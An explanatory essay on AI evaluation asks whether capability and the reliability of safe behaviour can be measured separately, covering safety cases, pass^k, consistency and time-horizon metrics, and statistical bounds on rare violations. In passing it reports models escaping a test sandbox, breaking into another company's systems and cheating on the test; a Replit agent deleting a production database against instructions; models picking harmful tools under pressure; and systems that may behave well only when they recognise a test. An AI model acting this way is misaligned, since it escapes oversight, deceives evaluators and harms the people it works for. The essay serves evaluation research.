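# Can an AI system's capability and the reliability of its safe behaviour be evaluated separately?

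## What is the difference between what an AI system can do and what it reliably does?

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they are likely to behave. Developers test a system before releasing it, and government institutes, auditors and academic researchers run their own tests. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a system can write working software, plan a laboratory procedure or break into a computer network. Others measure conduct, including whether the system would do such a thing when nobody wanted it to and how dependably it follows its operators' rules. Similarly, an accounting certificate helps an employer judge a bookkeeper's ability but hardly helps them judge how the bookkeeper will behave.

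Decisions about whether to release an AI system, and to whom, draw on tests of both its ability and its conduct. It therefore matters whether the two can be tested separately, or whether a test of one always assumes something about the other.

### The vocabulary

An output is what a system produces on one occasion, such as an answer, a file or an action. Performance is the observed record of success and failure on a set of tasks, such as eighteen correct answers out of twenty. Evaluators often measure performance with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The written part of a driving test works like this, and some people pass it but drive badly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators may confuse the quality they set out to assess with the metric, the formula that turns answers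 into a score.

An evaluator usually wants to know about a system's dispositions, which the record of its behaviour does not show directly. A disposition is a stable property defined by what a thing would do under specified conditions. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosophers' stock example of a wine glass. A glass in the cupboard is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Nobody can see its fragility the way they can see that an apple is red. Dispositions come in degrees, since some glasses break more easily than others, and a disposition may never show itself.

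Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. A capability is a disposition to succeed that varies with how demanding the task is. For example, a weightlifter is less likely to complete a lift as the bar gets heavier. A propensity, or tendency in everyday language, is a disposition to act in a certain way that varies with the incentives and cues in the situation. For example, a driver who habitually speeds is more likely to do so when he is late and less likely near a camera. Neither term implies that an AI system has motives or feelings.

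Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system behaves across repeated runs and changed conditions. A bus that comes at ten past eight every morning, even in snow, is reliable. An agent here means an AI system that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. It is like a friend who books your train tickets rather than only recommending a train, so if the friend makes a mistake, you have the wrong tickets.

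The last term is elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompting, tools or training, to bring out what a system can do. Weak elicitation can make a system look less capable than it is, just as a half-hearted breath in a lung test gives a low reading even when the lungs are healthy. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites this as an example of a capability that the research community had not noticed.

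### Able or unable, inclined or disinclined

In principle, an AI system can be able or unable to do something, and inclined or not inclined to do it, which gives four combinations. "Inclined" here means having a propensity to do it. Suppose the act is harmful and an evaluator watches the system through a series of tests.

| | Inclined | Disinclined |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The act occurs, at least when the situation invites it | Clean record in ordinary tests; the act may appear under strong elicitation |
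| **Unable** | Failed attempts, if the evaluator looks for attempts; otherwise a clean record | Clean record, even under strong elicitation |

An incident from July 2026 belongs in the top left. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skill when the models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as relayed in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was evidence both of the models' skill and, because they used that skill against an outside company, of their conduct.

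The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a hypothetical system that can write malicious code but does so only when someone explicitly directs it to. Evaluators would not learn about this restraint from a coding test, or about the skill from a log of the system's ordinary behaviour.

A system that is inclined to act dangerously but unable to do so is easier to overlook. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, argue that a model may lack a dangerous capability today and still have a propensity to use it once further training or better tools provide the means. Because this propensity would show little without the means to act on it, they gave models simulated tools that stood in for the missing capability. Under pressure, the models frequently chose the high-risk tools, although they could not have carried out the actions unaided.

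So a clean record is ambiguous, because a system that has caused no harm may be reliably safe or may simply be unable to cause it. If the evaluator counts only completed harm, systems in three of the four cells in the table have the same clean record. A system in the fourth cell, which is capable of harm and not reliably safe, can also have one if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves well during the test. Shevlane and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023.

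The ambiguity affects poor scores as well as clean records. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has a low tendency to manipulate. An evaluator who saw only the low persuasion score might attribute it to weak skills.

The table simplifies, because ability and inclination both come in degrees. A system may be barely able to do something, or inclined to do it only under high pressure.

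### "It cannot" and "it would not"

The two ways of having a clean record correspond to two ways of arguing that a system is safe. Both appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case would need to contain to argue that advanced AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

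What Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument is an argument that an AI system is not capable of causing a catastrophe. It starts with a red team, a group of testers who take the attacker's part. The team works out how the system, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out the real plan could also do. If the system still fails these tasks after being trained on them, evaluators can conclude that it lacks the ability, provided that the training brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues thought the premise about the red team could be difficult to justify, because users may connect the system to other software in ways the team never considered.

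Clymer and colleagues use the term "trustworthiness argument" for the claim that an AI system could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it consistently behaves as intended, for instance by following the developer's rules, and will continue to do so. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide variety of circumstances, but testers cannot reach all the circumstances that matter. Users, taken together, may search much harder for ways round the safeguards than the testers did. Some inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. A system might also behave well only while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling out this last possibility would require fundamental research advances.

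The inability argument is the easier of the two to make. If a plan includes a step that the system cannot perform, nobody has to check how the system would behave in every situation where it might pursue the plan. The argument appears to require no premise about the system's inclinations.

The argument from inability also works only for a limited time. One of its premises is that the system fails the proxy tasks, and better systems pass them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability and that later ones mostly could not, because systems would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and that the stakes would also be higher by then. Clymer and colleagues foresaw an intermediate stage in which developers argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the monitoring and restrictions around it. This argument can hold for longer,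 but it still depends on the system being unable to get past those safeguards, so further gains in capability weaken it too.

The premise that a system lacks a dangerous ability is already becoming harder to defend. More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They reported that multiple developers' own evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Failing to rule out an ability doesn't show that a system has it, but the developer can no longer claim that the system lacks it.

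### The distinction since 2023

Shevlane and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, made the distinction central to AI risk assessment in May 2023. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations, to test how far a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, to test how far it was inclined to. As a rule of thumb for combining the two, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. That assumption would stand until there was strong evidence of better conduct.

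They expected the alignment half to be harder to build because it requires assurance across a very wide range of settings. If a language model tells a tester that it does not object to being shut down, that is evidence about how it answers such questions, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

Both concepts have since become standard, though the vocabulary has shifted a little. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. They cite the European Union's code of practice for AI as one of the documents that now suggest considering propensities. Their battery, released in October 2026, covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power.

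Work on measuring propensities is still at an early stage. One language model wrote the test items and labelled each with the range of propensity levels at which a given answer would be right. A second model then judged the range without seeing the label. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. This check covered only the items and did not estimate any system's propensities. The Singapore group described the science of evaluating both propensities and capabilities as not fully mature.

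### Three senses of "reliable"

The literature on AI uses the word "reliable" in three different senses, which the example of a courier can illustrate. She may be reliable in that she delivers the parcels every day. She may also be reliable in that she keeps to the speed limit, on familiar roads and on diversions, in sun and in rain. And she may be reliable in that she keeps to the limit even when she is an hour late and a bonus depends on the last delivery.

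Repeated success is the sense of reliability closest to capability. It does not by itself make a system safe, since a system that consistently carried out a harmful task would be reliable in this sense.

Reliability can also mean keeping to constraints under ordinary variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers both senses. It splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines safety narrowly, as limited harm when something goes wrong. Its examples of failure include an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper studies natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks or the wider question of whether a system's values match people's.

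Sehwag and colleagues test whether AI systems keep to constraints when incentives push the other way. Their scenarios add time limits, scarce resources and similar pressures to a task that the system could finish sooner by breaking a rule. All the models in their main comparison, which date from 2025, chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a score of 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool under pressure. A record of good behaviour without pressure would have been a poor guide to that result.

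"Reliability of safe behaviour" covers keeping to constraints both in ordinary use and under pressure. A single incident often does not show which kind of reliability failed. For example, the fact that the Replit assistant deleted the database does not alone show whether it had lost track of the instruction or whether deletion looked like the quickest way to finish the job.

### Three claims about independence

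Writers often call capability and safe behaviour "independent". The word can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

The most modest claim is that what a system can do and what it reliably does are different concepts. Voudouris and colleagues make this claim when they call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent".

A stronger claim is that capability and safe behaviour vary independently across systems, so knowing how capable a system is doesn't help predict how safely it behaves. Sehwag and colleagues report something close to this for the models they tested. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one reliable within its limits. That is true, but a few such cases could occur even if capability and reliability were strongly correlated overall, positively or negatively.

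The remaining claim is that an evaluator can measure one of the two properties without assuming anything about the other. Sehwag and colleagues aim to do this by isolating propensity from capability. Whether any test achieves it is a separate question from how the two properties are distributed.

Two properties can be distinct and still be correlated or hard to measure separately. Height and weight are different concepts, and a bathroom scale works without a tape measure, yet tall people tend to weigh more. A star's true brightness and its distance from the Earth are also different concepts, and neither is much of a guide to the other. But an astronomer who knows only how bright the star looks cannot work out its true brightness without assuming a distance.

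## How do measures of capability and measures of reliability differ?

Most benchmark scores are averages, often from a single run of each task, so they don't show whether a system would get the same results if it repeated the tasks.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the other 40%, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each try. Both have an average success rate of 60%. A company could find out which tasks agent A can handle and give it only those, but it would have to check everything agent B did.

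### At least once, or every time

Evaluators can tell the two agents apart by running each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators average both over the tasks. Agent A passes the same 60% of tasks every time, so over five tries it scores 60% on both measures. Agent B has a 60% chance of passing any task on each try. It fails all five tries with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is about 99%. It passes all five with probability 0.6⁵, so its pass^5 is only about 8%.

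The first measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask for several versions of a program, test them automatically and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for tasks that have to be done correctly each time, such as processing an airline passenger's refund, where the airline cannot make several attempts and keep the best one.

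Which measure matters also depends on whether anybody wants the agent to succeed. Someone using an agent to break into a network may need only one success in a hundred tries, so pass@100 measures the danger better than the average success rate does. When the question is whether an agent keeps to its rules, one breach in a hundred runs may be too many. The relevant measure is then the chance that the agent keeps to its rules in all hundred runs, which is pass^100 with "kept the rules" in place of "finished the task".

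Evaluators estimate pass^k and pass@k from a limited set of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds on three runs out of five. Those five runs contain ten pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of the pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Both failed in one pair and at least one succeeded in the other nine, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. In general, with c successes in n runs, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k runs from n.

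These formulas assume that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only when earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run refunded an order, the second run faces a different task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that the shortcut of raising the average success rate to the power k requires independent runs, and that real runs often aren't independent. The shortcut also fails when some tasks are harder than others. For agent A, it would give 8% over five tries, but the true figure is 60%.

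Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task twenty times. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a company's records. Software resets the records before each run and afterwards checks that the agent changed the right records and no others.

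Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, succeeded on 66.5% of its tries, and on all twenty tries for 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, a model whose developer publishes its weights, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The two models were nine points apart on average, but thirty points apart when every try had to succeed. An agent like B with Claude Opus 5's average would have succeeded on all twenty tries for about 0.03% of tasks, so Claude Opus 5 is much closer to A. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, is closer to B. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 78% of them.

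An agent can fail this test by not finishing the job or by changing something that company policy did not allow it to change, and the score counts both in the same way. When Li and colleagues sorted the failures by their visible signs, 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures involved trouble with tools, such as not recovering from a failed look-up, and 2.0% were wrong changes to records. They caution that these labels do not establish why the failures happened. So pass^k measures how reliably an agent meets the benchmark's standard of success, and it measures safe behaviour only to the extent that this standard includes following the rules.

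### Consistency apart from success

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by an agent's average success rate and reliability by the share of tasks it completes on every run. These definitions are simple, but they mean an agent's reliability can never exceed its capability. An agent that always solved the same tenth of its tasks and always failed the rest would score 10% for reliability, even though its results would be perfectly predictable.

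Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency, which is as high for predictable failure as for predictable success. The consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Agent A has a p of 0 or 1 on every task, so it scores 1. Agent B has a p of 0.6 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

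An agent that fails every task every time also gets a consistency score of 1. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts. On 48 tasks of another type, it got 54% right at least once and 31% right every time. The same model can therefore be consistent on one kind of work and inconsistent on another, and a consistency score means little without the success rate.

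Using few runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, chance alone will push some of agent B's tasks towards all successes or all failures. This raises its expected score from 0.04 to about 0.23. Even an agent that flipped a coin would have an expected score of 0.2. Low scores from five runs are therefore, if anything, too high.

Outcome consistency is also not fully separate from capability. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². At an average of 60%, consistency can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 1, which is why A and B can differ so much. At 95%, it must be at least 0.81. Average success rate is therefore a poor guide to consistency in the middle of the range but a good one near the top.

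### How high to set the bar

Another way to include reliability in a capability score is to measure how hard tasks can get before an agent's success rate drops below a set level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation updates as it tests new systems, does this for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

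A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. On the current set, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. In both cases, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

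Figures from the old and new versions of METR's task suite should not be mixed. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The new suite raised METR's estimate of the 50% horizon by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the models had not changed. The new suite is also running out of tasks hard enough for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For models at that level, a ratio between the two horizons would reflect the limits of the tasks as much as the model.

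A 50% horizon could mean either that an agent always solves half the tasks of that length or that it solves each of them half the time. In METR's analysis of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's curve does not separate capability from reliability. Its formula has two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h, which could be read as capability, and a slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and could be read as something like reliability. The horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The same data determine both h and β, and an analysis by METR (2026) shows how strongly they affect each other. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into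 a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. To fit those failures the curve has to slope gently, and a gentle slope stays above 50% for longer. Without them the curve can be steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner and the model's headline score for hard tasks is lower. The effect is partly due to the choice of curve, and METR tried several others. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% bar and 2 at the 80% bar.

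For many uses, even an 80% success rate is a low standard, since few people would keep a bookkeeper who got one invoice in five wrong. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because the curve fits short tasks badly. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Even then, a horizon that starts at a few seconds or minutes can double many times and still be short.

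### Twelve measures, fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four dimensions, and repeated success belongs to only one of them. The ICML 2026 version of their study covers all four with twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: the result, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost and time |
| Robustness | Success under normal conditions against success when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
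| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its results: calibration, discrimination, and a combined figure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How many runs break no rule, and how serious the violations are in those that do |

An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reported 70% confidence on every task and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all, so its user would not know which results to check.

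Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed a fifth of the time. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the records for broken rules.

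Over those two years accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability, an average of several measures, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration and compliance, the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule, improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run.

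The overall score rose slowly partly because two ninths of it measures how well models cope with failing tools and changed formats, which most models already did well. Consistency scores are stronger evidence than the overall score that reliability has lagged, because they had plenty of room to improve and hardly did.

The gain in compliance is the result most relevant to safe behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. A model that calculates better will break that rule less often even if its tendency to follow rules is no stronger. Some of the improvement in compliance may therefore be an improvement in capability, and we cannot tell how much from this measure.

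Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because violations are rare, extreme cases that an average would hide. They calculate the safety score by multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity, on a scale that runs up to 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99% of runs and did the worst possible damage in the other 1% would score 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall average, that damage would lower the total by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a condition that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores. But the safety score is itself an average, and its scale gives a severe violation only four times the weight of a mild one, so anyone setting such a condition would also need to look at the individual violations.

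The study has other limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark, the study used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. A language model judges whether agents broke the rules, and it can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero and using a small number of runs may each make agents look steadier than they would be in use.

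The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard that links to the study's results, has paused adding new models. Li and colleagues tested later models, but only for repeated success. Claude Opus 5's score for succeeding twenty times in a row is still 19 points below its average.

### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

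One might object that a separate test of reliability is unnecessary because reliability should follow if capability keeps rising. A system that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is correct only at the limit of perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. At any lower accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. The bound on outcome consistency supports this reply, but it also shows that the reply weakens as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with an average of 99% must have a consistency of at least 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little once a system has nearly mastered a fixed set of tasks.

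That concession matters because plenty of useful work consists of fixed, easy tasks. The objection would be strongest there, but METR found that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. People do too, and METR mentions research that puts human error on trivial tasks at between one in 200 and one in 100. A system's success on long, difficult work therefore doesn't show that it will never fail at simple work.

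The objection also assumes that success includes good conduct. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has already offered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm follows. On a benchmark based only on the final booking, the agent could score 100% while skipping the check every time, and a fraudster who guessed a reference could exploit this. Greater capability would not correct the problem, because skipping the check does not lower the score.

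The same output can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system should be counted as reliable when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. A typical capability test would record this as an unsolved task. They would also count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, whereas most capability tests would give it full marks.

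The objection holds for repeated success on a fixed set of tasks, but only when the success rate is near 100%. It does not apply to following rules that the success score ignores. It also leaves open how high the success rate needs to be, since a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time still fails a thousand times in a million uses.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times and it never breaks a rule. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If each run independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before that chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

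If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without breaking a rule, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule in no more than 0.3% of runs. That still allows 3,000 violations in a million uses. The test is also unlikely to detect a lower but still worrying rate. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation, and it would then produce about a hundred violations in a million uses.

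To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that the international standard for industrial safety systems sets the same figure for dangerous failures at a level called SIL 4. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers in these fields also rely on knowledge of how the system works. Nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail, but nobody yet has a comparable catalogue for AI agents.

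A benchmark of ordinary size can be adequate for measuring an agent's capability but almost useless for measuring how reliably it behaves safely. If an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks, the evaluator already has a fair idea of its success rate, and another thousand tasks would only make the estimate more precise. But when an agent commits no violations in 100 runs, the evaluator knows only that its violation rate is probably below 3%.

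Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than running the same number of new ones. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and if all were clean and independent, the bound would be about 2.3%. But if an agent, like A, does the same thing every time it meets a task, the repeats add no information, so the evaluator has only 26 observations and the bound is about 11%. More tasks are therefore useful for testing a consistent agent, while more runs of each task are useful if the agent is inconsistent. An evaluator needs some idea of the agent's consistency before calculating a bound from its clean record.

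Evaluators can find rare failures more efficiently by creating the conditions that provoke them. Pan and colleagues recommend this because random testing may seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk. They suggest using corrupted memory, malicious documents and forbidden targets within the agent's reach. But the failure rate in these tests does not estimate how often the agent will fail in use, unless the evaluator also knows how often users will meet the same conditions.

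The same problem affects records from real use, which often include the number of failures but not the number of chances to fail. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The rate per mile can be calculated because California's records include mileage, but lists of AI incidents rarely include the number of uses, so a failure rate usually can't be calculated from them.

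The 3/n bound also assumes that each test run is a random draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. A thousand clean runs with polite customers and working software provide a bound only for those conditions, and not for angry customers, for deadlines of the kind that made agents break rules in the experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, or for a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of reliability must come with a definition of failure and a description of the conditions it covers. After an update to the model, its instructions or its tools, the developer has to test the affected parts again, because earlier clean runs may no longer count towards n.

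## Does a capability score depend on what the system is trying to do?

A failed task lowers a capability score whatever caused the failure. A chatbot that declines to write a phishing email scores zero, and so does one that tries but writes a useless email. An evaluator who wants to know what a system can do therefore has to decide how to count runs in which it was not trying to do the task.

### Able to succeed if it tried

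Some philosophers define a person's ability to do something as the fact that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

They arrive at this by ruling out simpler tests. A model might answer a single question correctly by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks words at random. It could produce any answer a language model can, including the right one, but nobody would say it could do arithmetic. Success therefore has to be reliable over many questions. It also depends on background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, so one might say a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners have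 this definition in mind.

But this definition still counts coincidental success as capability. Their example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may get every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Language models have succeeded in both ways. GPT-4 had largely memorised one standard set of questions about cause and effect. An older model, BERT, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

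Harding and Sharadin exclude these cases by requiring that the model was "trying". In their sense, a model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing it. They suggest a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same otherwise. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator only rewords the question. A model told to answer 57 to every question gets the original sum right but still answers 57 when the numbers change, so it wasn't trying to add. A model can pass this test with wrong answers, because it can try to add and fail.

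To evaluate a capability, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts to answer. The model has the capability if its remaining answers are reliably successful under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts only a narrow range of the questions.

On this account, putting a few solved examples before a question helps get the model to attempt the right task, while asking for intermediate steps raises its chance of succeeding when it does attempt the task. Different models respond to different prompts, so Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, rather than the same conditions. An evaluator could try to abuse this by putting the answer in the prompt, but a model that merely repeats the prompt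 is not attempting the task, so those outputs would be discarded.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfil them. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the model keeps the ability to do so, including that such training changes the model little compared with its original training and that a small amount of further training undoes it. A chatbot that never writes hate speech for ordinary users may therefore still be able to write it.

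### Does "trying" assume that a model has goals?

People usually try to do things because they want something, so one might object that "would succeed if it tried" makes sense only if a language model has goals. An evaluator would then have to establish what the model wants before establishing what it can do.

Harding and Sharadin reply that their account needs no such claim. They stay neutral on whether models are agents, and point out that we already talk about the abilities of things that have no goals. For example, we say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, or that some enzymes are not able to digest certain proteins. When we explain an output as directed at addition, we are predicting what the model would have answered if the numbers or the wording had been different. Similarly, when chess players say that a computer is trying to trap the queen, the description helps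 them predict its next moves, whatever is happening inside the machine.

This answers the objection about goals, but the evaluator still has to judge what the system was doing each time, and cannot always tell from the behavioural test. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Two explanations of the system's behaviour may also predict the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators will sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model.

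They also discuss a harder case, in which safety training works so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would probably say that such a model can no longer produce hate speech, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the same problem from human examples, such as a person who could dance well but becomes so nervous whenever she tries that she only flails.

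Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix, which is to count a model as able to do something only if some action that would bring it about is "practically available" to it. They suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to take that action. But that likelihood depends partly on the model's inclinations, so the fix would make propensity part of the definition of capability. The case is hypothetical for now, because people keep finding prompts that get past safety training.

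### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists who study people at work have a similar problem. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared records of supermarket cashiers' performance on ordinary shifts with their performance in a short test, in which the cashiers knew they were being measured and had been asked to do their best. The correlation was low, so a cashier's speed in the test was a poor guide to her speed on an ordinary day. In later research on various kinds of work, the correlation was about 0.4, which is moderate.

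Sackett and his co-authors attributed the gap mainly to effort. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list the three conditions under which a test measures maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone should then work hard, so differences between people should mostly reflect ability. Typical performance, over ordinary weeks when nobody seems to be watching, reflects both ability and effort.

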